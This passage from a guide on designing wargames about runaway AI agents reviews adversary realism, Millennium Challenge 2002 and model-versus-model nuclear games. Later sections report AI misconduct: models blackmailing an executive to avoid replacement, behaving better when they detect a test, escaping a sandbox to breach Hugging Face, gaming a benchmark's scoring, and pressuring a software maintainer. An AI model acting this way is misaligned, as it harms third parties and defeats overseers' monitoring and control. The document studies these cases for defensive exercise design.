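A designer who calls an adversary realistic may mean any of several things. The most modest claim is that Red looks plausible to experts. Experts catch silly mistakes, but they also tend to find an adversary plausible when it does what they expected. A designer may instead claim that Red could have made any move that matters to the game's question. It is harder to show that Red responds to incentives as the real actor would, for example that an extortion gang lowers its ransom demand when it learns that the victim has good backups. The hardest claim to support is that the real actor, in the same position, would do what Red did.

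How far anyone can check these claims depends on the adversary:

| Claim | State | Criminal group | Runaway AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks plausible to experts | Yes. Some people have studied one government for decades. | Yes. Investigators and negotiators have dealt with many gangs. | Experts have opinions, but few real cases to test them against. |
| Had the relevant options | Mostly, from known forces and past crises. | Mostly, from past cases, though methods change. | Only relative to the capabilities the designers stipulate. |
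| Responds to incentives correctly | Partly, from past crises. | Often, because gangs mostly want money and repeat themselves. | Only through tests on existing models, which may recognise a test. |
| Predicts real conduct | Rarely, in a crisis without precedent. | Sometimes, for common crimes. | Not yet. |

Even when playing a state, a Red player who has read all the published doctrine may play too boldly. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that governments trying to deter an enemy overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts are seldom published.

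There are very few recorded cases of runaway AI systems. The Hugging Face break-in, which Epstein turned into scripted games, shows that agents can end up where nobody sent them, but not what such agents usually do next. Robot Insurgency avoided this problem by keeping its agents silent and having nobody play them.

Penhallow's designers therefore shouldn't claim to predict anything. They can claim, and a reader can check, that Red had the relevant options and that its moves followed from a goal and a set of capabilities the designers wrote down before play.

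### A script, an expert, a menu or a model

With a script, the designers write Red's moves in advance, as RAND did for the second turn of Robot Insurgency. Experts can review the moves line by line, but Red cannot respond to incentives. A script is good enough if the designers want to study only Blue's first reaction.

Human experts playing Red respond to Blue's moves and can surprise both Blue and the organisers. They also bring their own aims and habits, so sessions with different Red players may amount to different games. Human instincts are a further problem when Red represents software. A player may attack out of boredom or irritation, which is not evidence of how a runaway agent would behave.

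A menu limits Red to a list of effects that its stipulated capabilities allow. A person, a die or a computer picks from the list. This makes the options visible, so a critic can point to a missing one. But the designers' choice of options, and any scores they attach to those options, shape what happens.

A language model can play Red hundreds of times at little cost and may propose moves the staff had not considered. Its moves depend on both its training and the wording of its instructions, and it is hard to tell which produced a particular move.

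For most organisations, it is probably best to have a person choose the adversary's moves from a menu, and to use a language model beforehand to help find missing options. Panda and Reddie similarly recommend using models to help human players think through an adversary's likely responses, while people still make the decisions.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers who give Red to a strong human player must decide how much freedom to allow. The best-known dispute about this concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military experiment that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Teachers of wargaming have long used it as an example of how not to run a game, according to the War on the Rocks article *Six Rules for Wargaming*. Both writers did red-team work for the experiment.

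*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Blue represented American forces in 2007, with some equipment the Pentagon did not expect to have until well after that. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded Red, which represented a hostile power in the Gulf. Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, with missiles from land, aircraft and merchant ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. Red sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in what Van Riper remembered as five or ten minutes.

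The control team refloated the ships. It later forbade Red to fire on the aircraft carrying Blue's troops, and told it to put its air defences in the open, where Blue could easily destroy them. When Van Riper complained to General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the event, Kernan replied, "You are playing out of character." Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander six days into the event.

Kernan's remark shows why expert judgment of plausibility is a weak test. Kernan, an experienced officer, judged that the adversary would never have attacked this way, but he had picked Van Riper for being devious, and the attack had just worked.

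Van Riper then wrote a report, which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) had asked for it. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) takes the limits on Red one at a time and rates how much each would affect the assessment of the concepts under test. Some examples:

| Limit on Red | Van Riper's rating of its effect |
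|---|---|
| The simulated news media favoured Blue and never questioned its plans | Minor |
| Red could not lay mines or stage attacks while Blue's forces were arriving | Moderate |
| Red could not start significant attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning | Significant |
| Red had to hold back, for two days, its strategy of confusing Blue about who was in charge | Significant |

From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's staff. Van Riper wrote that Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy" commander. The control team sent messages specifying which of Red's air-defence launchers were already dead and which had their radars switched on.

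Kernan's defence is better than its reputation. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing transcript, he distinguishes an exercise, which assesses forces' readiness, from an experiment, which tests a hypothesis and has to reach the events that test it. Nextgov (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar distinction. Kernan had some real transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had spread persistent chemicals on the landing area, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the schedule and the available training areas allowed neither.

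Kernan also gave a reason to doubt Red's famous victory. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes close to shore, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match them. This put Blue's ships in plain view of the coast, when the navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the software's ship defences because they had been shooting at simulated commercial traffic. Red's victory is therefore poor evidence about what would happen to a real fleet.

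The official final report, which Zenko quotes, acknowledges that the organisers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this guaranteed Blue's later victory. So neither side's victory shows much about a real war.

Some results are still valid because they didn't depend on what Red did. Kernan reported that Blue's commander stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. That result is useful, at least where nobody is jamming the signal. The experiment could not show whether the landing would have worked against people free to shoot at the aircraft. Zenko says that officials claimed to have validated every major concept. Kernan was more careful at the briefing, saying that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward.

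The surprise attack also taught Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, something that a compliant adversary could not have, even though the simulation exaggerated the damage. Bell called the event a "eureka" moment and later set up at least 20 red teams.

Organisers will always have to limit Red somehow. They should set these limits before play where possible, tell Red about them, and record any limit they add later with an estimate of which findings it affects, as Van Riper did. If Penhallow's control team tells Red at three o'clock to leave the payroll company alone so that the session can finish on time, the organisers can still describe in the after-action report how the group warned its customers, but not whether it protected the payroll company.

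### How closely models play like people

If a language model replaced Red's players, the argument would at least no longer be about the retired general. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison of models with human players. It compared 214 national security experts in 48 teams with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) in the same game. But both the people and the models played American officials advising the president in a crisis with China near Taiwan, so the results apply to Red only indirectly.

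The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. In the first move, players set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second, the weapon had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Each model simulated a whole team, including its discussion, 80 times in each configuration.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. For these actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference, but with 48 human teams they could have missed a moderate one. The oldest model matched the experts on the most actions, so a designer shouldn't assume that a newer model plays more like a person.

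Both people and models changed their choices when the scenario made China more or less aggressive, which is some evidence that the models respond to an opponent. But after de-escalating in the first move, the models were more likely than people to act aggressively in the second. The chance was 65% for human teams, 85% for GPT-3.5, 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o.

The biggest worry for anyone planning to use a model as Red should be that it may not play the character it is given. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some simulated teams as a strict pacifist, and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, the descriptions made no statistically significant difference to any model's actions. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another, even when the instructions told them to discuss the options. Newer models may well do better at both. But until someone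 tests the particular model, a designer who tells it to play a patient criminal and then a reckless one may get the same adversary twice.

### Nuclear crises with models on both sides

Several experiments have had models play against each other. An early one, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Those models are now several generations old, so the paper is mainly of historical interest, but it set the expectation of escalation that later researchers tested.

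Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. In each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Before choosing, a model had to assess the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It also announced an intention, which it did not have to follow.

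At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, though in two of them a random accident that Payne had built into the game raised a lesser choice to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which models chose 45 times, or about 7% of their choices.

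Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for the models to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. The models did not see the numerical value of each option, but they saw after every turn who had gained.

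The scoring also made a threat to destroy cities count for much less until somebody had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so a player that wanted its largest threats to count had a reason to use one. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that backing down would make allies defect, and another included the line "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Given these incentives, an adversary that never concedes may just be playing the game well.

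GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, its highest move had a median score of 175 on a scale that ends at 1,000, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, the median was 900 and it won 75% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Anyone who tests a model's behaviour as Red should still try it with and without time pressure, because a calm session might escalate if the facilitator announces that play ends in ten minutes.

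### Training data or game design

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let AI players choose their own aims and describe any move they liked. The states demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

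League and Dawson suggest that the objectives written into a game cause the escalation, rather than the models' own dispositions. Panda and Reddie had blamed the training data. Strategists have written much more about threats, resolve and victory than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. A model trained on this writing would have learned from many more examples of escalation than of restraint.

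League and Dawson accept that their runs cannot decide between these explanations. Their game differed from Payne's in two important ways at once:

| | Models choose from a menu | Models describe their own moves |
|---|---|---|
| The game sets the goal | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use |
| Players choose their own goals | No runs | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war |

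If Payne's models escalated more than League and Dawson's first players, the cause could be the goal, the menu, or a difference in scenario or model. The right-hand column is more informative, since only the goal is supposed to have changed between the second and third versions. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If such games led to war half the time, three runs would all end peacefully one time in eight.

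More runs of the same kind would not fully settle the question, because both explanations could be true. A model might learn coercive moves in training but rarely use them until somebody gives it a goal that coercion would serve. In that case, either removing the goal or changing the training data would prevent the escalation.

Payne's results suggest that game design and training both matter. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about losing allies, neither side went beyond talking about nuclear weapons for 40 turns, although one side was slowly losing ground. Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns of the same scenario, so game design alone cannot explain the difference. GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently in other scenarios, which training alone cannot easily explain.

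*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes another set of simulations in which models usually kept nuclear use limited. Decisive victories were rare in those simulations, whereas all of Payne's games had a winner because the rules provided one.

League and Dawson propose running the missing comparisons with one fixed model version and one scenario, changing only the goals and the move format. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs. With 100 runs in each of the table's four cells, a rate near 50% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, enough to detect a large effect. More runs would make the estimates more precise, but they would not show whether the model resembles a real adversary. League and Dawson point out that repeating a biased measurement does not remove the bias.

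Whichever side of this argument is right, the sentence that states Red's goal may determine much of what Red does. Designers who write only one version of that sentence cannot tell which of their findings depend on it.

### Whether an AI system should play an AI adversary

Panda and Reddie object to games between models mainly because these produce data about models, when wargames are supposed to study people. That may be an advantage if the adversary is itself an AI system. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that a model never arrives with a personal grudge against the facilitator, as a human player might, but runaway agents wouldn't have one either.

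A model in a game may be acting a part. In Payne's game, one leader's profile described an unpredictable man whose decision style was "intuitive with bravado". Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a tool it used intentionally. Payne treats this as evidence of the model's strategic self-awareness, but Gemini also seems to be repeating its character profile. Payne answers the general worry by pointing out that every model played both leaders and kept its own recognisable way of playing. That is a fair answer about the patterns of play, but it does not show that the stated reasons were more than part of the role.

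A model told to play a runaway AI system can draw on plenty of fiction. League and Dawson saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Experts might even find the resulting villain plausible, because they know the same stories.

Designers can instead give the model an ordinary job, without mentioning a role, and see what it does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues had models handle email at a fictional company, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one experiment, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

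We can't infer from this comparison that 55.1% is the rate to expect outside the laboratory, because the model sorted the runs into the two groups, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The influence could also have run in the other direction, if noticing such a convenient opportunity for blackmail led the model to conclude that somebody had staged it.

Later work addressed this problem more directly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, manipulated whether a model's reasoning treated the task as a test. Models took fewer covert actions when it did and more when it did not. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes behaved worse after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. In both studies, the models behaved well at least partly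 because they recognised a test.

In a wargame, the briefing tells the model that this is a game, so the model doesn't need to detect it. It may then behave too well because nothing is at stake, or too badly because the role seems to call for a villain. Nobody knows how large either error is, so a designer cannot correct for them. The model in the game would also differ from the escaped system in its training, tools and task. Payne's three models played very differently from one another even with the same instructions.

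A language model can help identify what runaway agents might try, because people can check each suggestion against the stipulated capabilities. But the moves it chooses when playing Red are not good evidence of what such agents would do.

### Three adversaries for Penhallow

Penhallow's designers choose a menu and ask two people to play Red from it. A week before the game, they show the starting-state sheet to a security specialist and to language models from two companies. They ask each to suggest what the agents might do next, describing only the effect of each move. Most of the suggestions are already on the sheet or go beyond what it allows. Two are new and reasonable, so the designers add them to the hidden column. One lets the agents go quiet at one organisation for a few hours so that its staff think they have gone, and the other lets the agents send one message to Penhallow.

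Red now has four cards:

- spread to one more organisation
- go quiet at one organisation
- use more computing time where the agents already are
- send a message

Red may play one card at two o'clock and another at four. It plays none before two, so that every group has the same morning. The designers write this limit down in advance and note that, because of it, the game cannot show how the group would handle a more active adversary in the first four hours.

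They then write three briefs for Red. The cards, the odds and the dice rolls are the same in all three, and only the goal changes:

| Brief | The agents' goal | Red's probable first card |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | Complete a long forecasting job that a customer has since cancelled | Use more computing time |
| Persist | Keep at least some copies running | Go quiet |
| Grow | Get access to as many machines as possible | Spread |

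If the agents in Grow could reach more organisations than the others, the board could not tell whether the group had reacted to their goal or to their reach. A criminal gang is not among the three because, according to the sheet, nobody is directing the agents. A gang would also have money, patience and the ability to make phone calls, so its capabilities would not match those of the others. The board could request a separate game about a gang, with its own starting state.

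Before the session, the Red players work through a sample afternoon under each of the three briefs. A colleague who hasn't read the briefs then tries to match each set of moves to a goal. If the colleague can't, the briefs don't produce distinct adversaries and need more work. The same check would detect a language model that played pacifists and sociopaths the same way.

Running three briefs with both the informed and the uninformed version would take six groups, and Penhallow has only two, the crisis group and its deputies. Both play against the Persist brief, so the two versions can still be compared. After play, but before anybody reveals the hidden facts, the facilitator reads each group the news it would have received under the other two briefs and asks what it would have done. These answers are weaker evidence than decisions made during play, partly because the group has already played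 one version. The after-action report should label them as answers to hypothetical questions.

Suppose play reaches two o'clock in the position that the first turn left, with agents still at the university and the payroll company but unable to spread. Under Persist, the agents go quiet at the university, which tells Penhallow that its machines now look clean. Under Finish, they use more computing time at the payroll company, which warns that the wages may be late. Under Grow, they try to enter another organisation and fail, and its manager calls Penhallow to complain. One group's results might look like this:

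| What the group did or said it would do | Finish | Persist | Grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the service running until two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warned the two hospitals before discussing a shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switched off the service by five | Yes | No | Yes |
| Issued a public warning | No | No | Yes |

The finding about the hospitals holds across all three adversaries, so the designers keep it. The first row also holds, but only because Red had no cards to play before two, so it isn't evidence about the agents' goals. The time of the shutdown does depend on the adversary, and the report should include this along with the group's explanation that it relaxed when the university reported clean machines. The board might decide that someone should ask for proof in future.

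The same designers invented all three adversaries and may have overlooked the same possibility each time. The facilitator therefore ends by asking what the agents could have done to make the group discuss a shutdown before calling the hospitals. If someone gives a good answer that the stipulated capabilities allow, the designers write a fourth brief.

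## Keeping the exercise itself from causing harm

Penhallow's designers now have a starting-state sheet, a set of injects, three briefs for Red and a rulings log. The game will end at about five o'clock, but people who never attended may read these documents later. An exercise can therefore cause harm through its documents as well as during play.

### What the documents give away

The first risk to arise is that someone could learn how to attack from the scenario paper. To make the story convincing, a designer explains how the intruder got in, and an explanation that convinces an engineer may also be detailed enough for an attacker to follow.

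There seems to be no public case of a criminal using documents from a tabletop exercise. The nearest documented case involves AI agents and a technical test, ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking the test in July 2026 got onto the internet, where some read the test's published paper and code. The code made it easy to produce answers without solving the problems. The agents also learned about a scoring check that OpenAI's version of the test did not use, and many spent days trying to get around it.

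There was good reason to publish ExploitGym, since other people need its code to run the test. A wargame that starts after the intrusion never uses the intruder's route, so its designers have no such reason to describe it. They can limit the scenario to what the intruder has achieved, although this gives sceptical specialists less to examine.

Pandemic exercises work in much the same way. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* describes an October 2019 exercise in New York in which 15 leaders from business, government and public health responded to a fictional virus, with fictional figures for its impact. Eric Toner, who led the exercise team, said in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins initiative hopes to better prepare for pandemics* that the center's exercises try to show the economic and social consequences of a severe pandemic as well as the medical ones. A minister deciding whether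 to close the airports needs to know how many people are ill and how fast the number is rising, but not how to make the virus. RAND's Viral Uplift also starts after the release.

An after-action report is harder to make safe, because it describes a real organisation. Penhallow's report would show that only the chief executive may switch off the service, and that a restart takes nine hours instead of the planned six. Neither fact is an attack method, but an extortionist could work out from them that the time to strike is while the chief executive is on a long flight. Replacing methods with effects doesn't help here, because the report's findings are themselves the weaknesses an attacker could use.

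Penhallow can put these details in a restricted annex, a separate document with a list of people allowed to read it. Penhallow can publish the public version once somebody else also has the authority to order a shutdown, and state in it that the company has made the change. Until then, other companies with the same gap will not hear about it.

Reports on real incidents vary in how much they reveal. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's account of the July break-in contains lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's 37-page report contains no code and omits the instructions it gave the agents. Hugging Face's account is probably more useful to other defenders, but it might also be more useful to attackers if similar weaknesses exist elsewhere. OpenAI's report also calls one affected service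 "Organization 1", a simple precaution that an after-action report can copy.

### Live agents that leave the exercise

Some organisers may want to stage an intrusion by releasing a real AI agent on a test network. In July 2026, two organisations showed how that can go wrong. Both were running evaluations (tests of what a model can do) rather than wargames, but a staged intrusion would need the same kind of containment.

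On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models were taking the ExploitGym test with some of their usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's technical report in August, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products. Forlini reports that outside investigators counted about 700 agents in the attack.

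OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Its technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet when they should not |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to the agents. On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, repairs it and resumes testing |
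| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to learn that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had reported the hack to the FBI, according to Reuters reporting in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them. OpenAI's statement of 21 July said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is generous, because the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. The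 company connected it to the hack four days after the public announcement, having found Hugging Face credentials in its investigation and asked Hugging Face about them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident within days. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran 122 attempts at a cyber security challenge using seven models. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier,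 stopped them.

AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, but the actions had begun three days before that. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, but it had not told them what was off limits online. Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had that access and the models' safety filters were turned off.

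Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a failure that scenario writers could easily repeat. Anthropic had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. Penhallow's designers should therefore check whether each name they invent is already in use, because a player might telephone its real owner.

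Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that these cases had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin says. This is mostly right, but at OpenAI a monitoring tool did raise an alert on 27 June, and better monitoring would not have fixed the on-duty staff's decision to let the evaluation continue.

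The safeguards are tight limits on what an agent can reach, monitoring during the test, and clear authority to stop it. They add expense and delay. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. Limits also make a test less realistic, which is why AISI had allowed internet access.

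### Stipulating an intrusion or staging one

Safety is a strong reason to stipulate the intrusion. In an aftermath game, the 400 agents exist only on paper and cannot attack anyone. If the board wants to know whom its crisis group would call, releasing a real agent would add a serious risk without helping the board find out.

Penhallow uses language models, one as a second adjudicator and others to suggest moves for Red. These models need no tools or connection to other systems, because a person can paste in the question and copy out the answer. The models then cannot look anything up, and the copying takes a few minutes each turn, but these are minor drawbacks.

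A game can study decisions like the one at OpenAI on 27 June without a live agent. The organisers could show duty engineers an ambiguous alert, tell them that stopping the evaluation would waste a week's work, and ask what they would do. Some groups could play under the 30-minute rule and others without it. If engineers playing under the rule keep finding reasons to call the alert false just before the 30 minutes are up, the rule may not be working as intended.

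Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, argues in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* that a company should know whether it could detect an AI at work on its systems and shut it down quickly. A game can show who would give the order to shut it down and how long they would argue first, but only a test on a real system can show whether the alert would go off and how quickly the shutdown would work.

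OpenAI's tests after the incident produced two results that discussion alone could not have. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this may be too optimistic because it improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

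Live agents also do things that designers would not have thought to write into a scenario. Some agents in the July incident hesitated to attack a company outside their task, then carried on after another agent sent them a "GO". Others read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join. Before July, players might not have believed a scenario that included both kinds of agent.

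An organisation that only wants to test its alarms has a safer option. An engineer at Penhallow can write a simple program that does one harmless thing the alarm should notice, such as connecting at three in the morning to another machine that Penhallow owns. This tests the alarm and the person who answers it, but only a contained test with a real agent can show whether a capable agent could avoid setting the alarm off.

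### Injects that people mistake for real events

On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill by playing staff a recorded warning of a missile attack. The US Federal Communications Commission later found that the recording contained both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". An employee believed the attack was real and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

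Participants can also mistake a real event for part of the exercise. If the head of security gets a call about a real failure, everyone in the room may assume it is another inject from the control team. Mythos 5 made a similar error in another of Anthropic's incidents. It reasoned early on that one of its planned actions would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It went ahead, and 15 real systems ran its malicious software.

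Organizers should mark every inject as part of the exercise and make sure players know that anything unmarked is real. The mark should appear at the beginning and end of each message and on any image, because people forward messages and crop pictures. The text should not contradict the mark with phrases such as "this is not a drill."

Players also make phone calls. Penhallow's group will want to warn two hospitals, and a real hospital pharmacist who believes the warning may start ordering medicines by hand. The control team should give the players a list of phone numbers that all ring in the control room, where someone plays the hospital.

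The marking reminds players that they are in a game, which probably makes it less stressful. Marking also rules out surprise drills, in which staff do not know that the event is an exercise. Penhallow loses little by giving these up, because its board wants to know what the group would decide, and the players were told about the game when they were invited.

### The claims that followed Event 201

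Event 201 was a three-and-a-half-hour exercise with an invited audience of nearly 130 and a public livestream. Players watched pre-recorded news broadcasts about a fictional coronavirus pandemic. Within about three months, a real coronavirus was spreading in China, and people were asking whether the exercise had predicted it. Others later claimed that the organisers had planned the pandemic.

The organisers replied on 24 January 2020 in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*. They wrote that they had explicitly said the scenario was not a prediction, that the figures for their fictional virus did not resemble those for the new one, and that they were not predicting 65 million deaths from the new virus. The exercise's web page now opens with a notice that the scenario and its figures are fictional.

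The organisers said during the exercise that it was not a prediction, but the claims spread anyway, so a disclaimer is not enough. The news broadcasts are the most obvious weak point, because someone who sees only a short clip might miss the disclaimer and see just a newsreader describing a pandemic. Organisers can label every frame "fictional". Before the event, they can also publish their reason for choosing the scenario, so that a later coincidence looks less mysterious. Neither measure will deter people who are determined to believe in a plot.

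Event 201's designers could also have invented a virus that belonged to no real family. That would have made the coincidence less striking, but the health officials in the audience might have found the scenario less convincing. Holding the event in private would have prevented the clips, but it would have been a bigger sacrifice because the center wanted to inform the public as well as the players. Penhallow's board isn't trying to inform the public, so it doesn't need to film anything.

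### Scenarios that AI systems read

Published scenarios about runaway AI may also end up in the text that developers use to train new models. A model trained on many stories about AI systems deceiving people and escaping may be more likely to do the same.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) gives direct evidence that stories can affect a model's behaviour. It reports tests of older Claude models trained on several kinds of text. Stories about AI systems behaving well improved the models' conduct, as did documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Practice in advising people on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but did not help in separate audits.

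These results apply only loosely to exercise papers. Anthropic deliberately trained the models on texts chosen for their good influence, whereas an exercise paper would be a tiny part of an enormous collection that nobody had chosen for that purpose. The experiments also did not show that stories about misbehaviour push a model the other way, though one might infer it from them. Penhallow's after-action report is very unlikely to make any model worse. A large public library of vivid scenarios, with long passages written in the voice of a scheming machine, would be a more reasonable concern.

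The precautions take little effort. Designers can describe what the agents did without writing speeches for them. They can also include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find a document and remove it from their training data. The string works only if developers look for it, and removing the document also leaves future models knowing less about how people plan to handle such incidents.

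Published papers can also affect an AI system more directly than through training. The ExploitGym agents found the paper online while taking the test. If Penhallow publishes its starting-state sheet and later gives a model with internet access a part in the same game, the model could look up the hidden column, and so could the company's own staff. The sheet should stay private until the last group has played.

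### A review before anyone plays

Penhallow's designers set aside a day to check every document before the first session. They work through five steps:

1. **Replace methods with effects.** Wherever a sentence explains how something happened, they write down what resulted. They then check whether any ruling depended on the words they removed.
2. **Separate the public version from the restricted annex.** Real recovery times, telephone numbers and gaps in authority go into the annex, which lists its permitted readers and says when to destroy the copies.
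3. **Ask an uninvolved specialist to read for usable detail.** The specialist reads everything together, because details that are harmless separately may be useful in combination, and answers one question: what could a hostile reader do with these documents that they could not do before?
4. **Mark every inject as an exercise.** The mark includes the control room's telephone number, so that anyone who receives a stray message can check it.
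5. **Plan the stop signal.** Anyone can stop play by saying "Stop, real event", without having to justify it. A named person who is not playing decides when to resume.

The designers try the procedure on two sentences. The draft scenario paper reads, "The agents reached the payroll company through one of its suppliers, and it has not noticed them." Nobody could use that to attack anything, but it mentions a route, and a curious player would ask which supplier. The designers check their list of moves and find that none of the odds depends on the supplier, so they change the sentence to "The agents are running on a payroll company's machines, and it has not noticed them." They put it in the hidden column, which stays out of the public version until both groups have played.

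The other sentence is an email that the control team may send to the head of communications during the afternoon: "Three thousand people will go unpaid tonight unless Penhallow acts by six." It contains no method, but the specialist points out that if somebody forwarded it, Penhallow's own employees might think it was about their wages. It is also wrong, because in the starting state the wages will be late, not unpaid. The new version, which is followed by the control room's number, reads: "EXERCISE. A fictional payroll company says 3,000 people will be paid late if the agents are still on its machines at six. EXERCISE." This is less dramatic, but the head of communications has the same decision to make.

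A session that the stop signal interrupts for half an hour is no longer quite comparable with one that ran straight through. The observers record when play stopped and what the players talked about in the break. The designers accept the weaker comparison because a player who is reluctant to spoil it may also hesitate to report a real emergency, such as a fire.

### Secrecy and outside review

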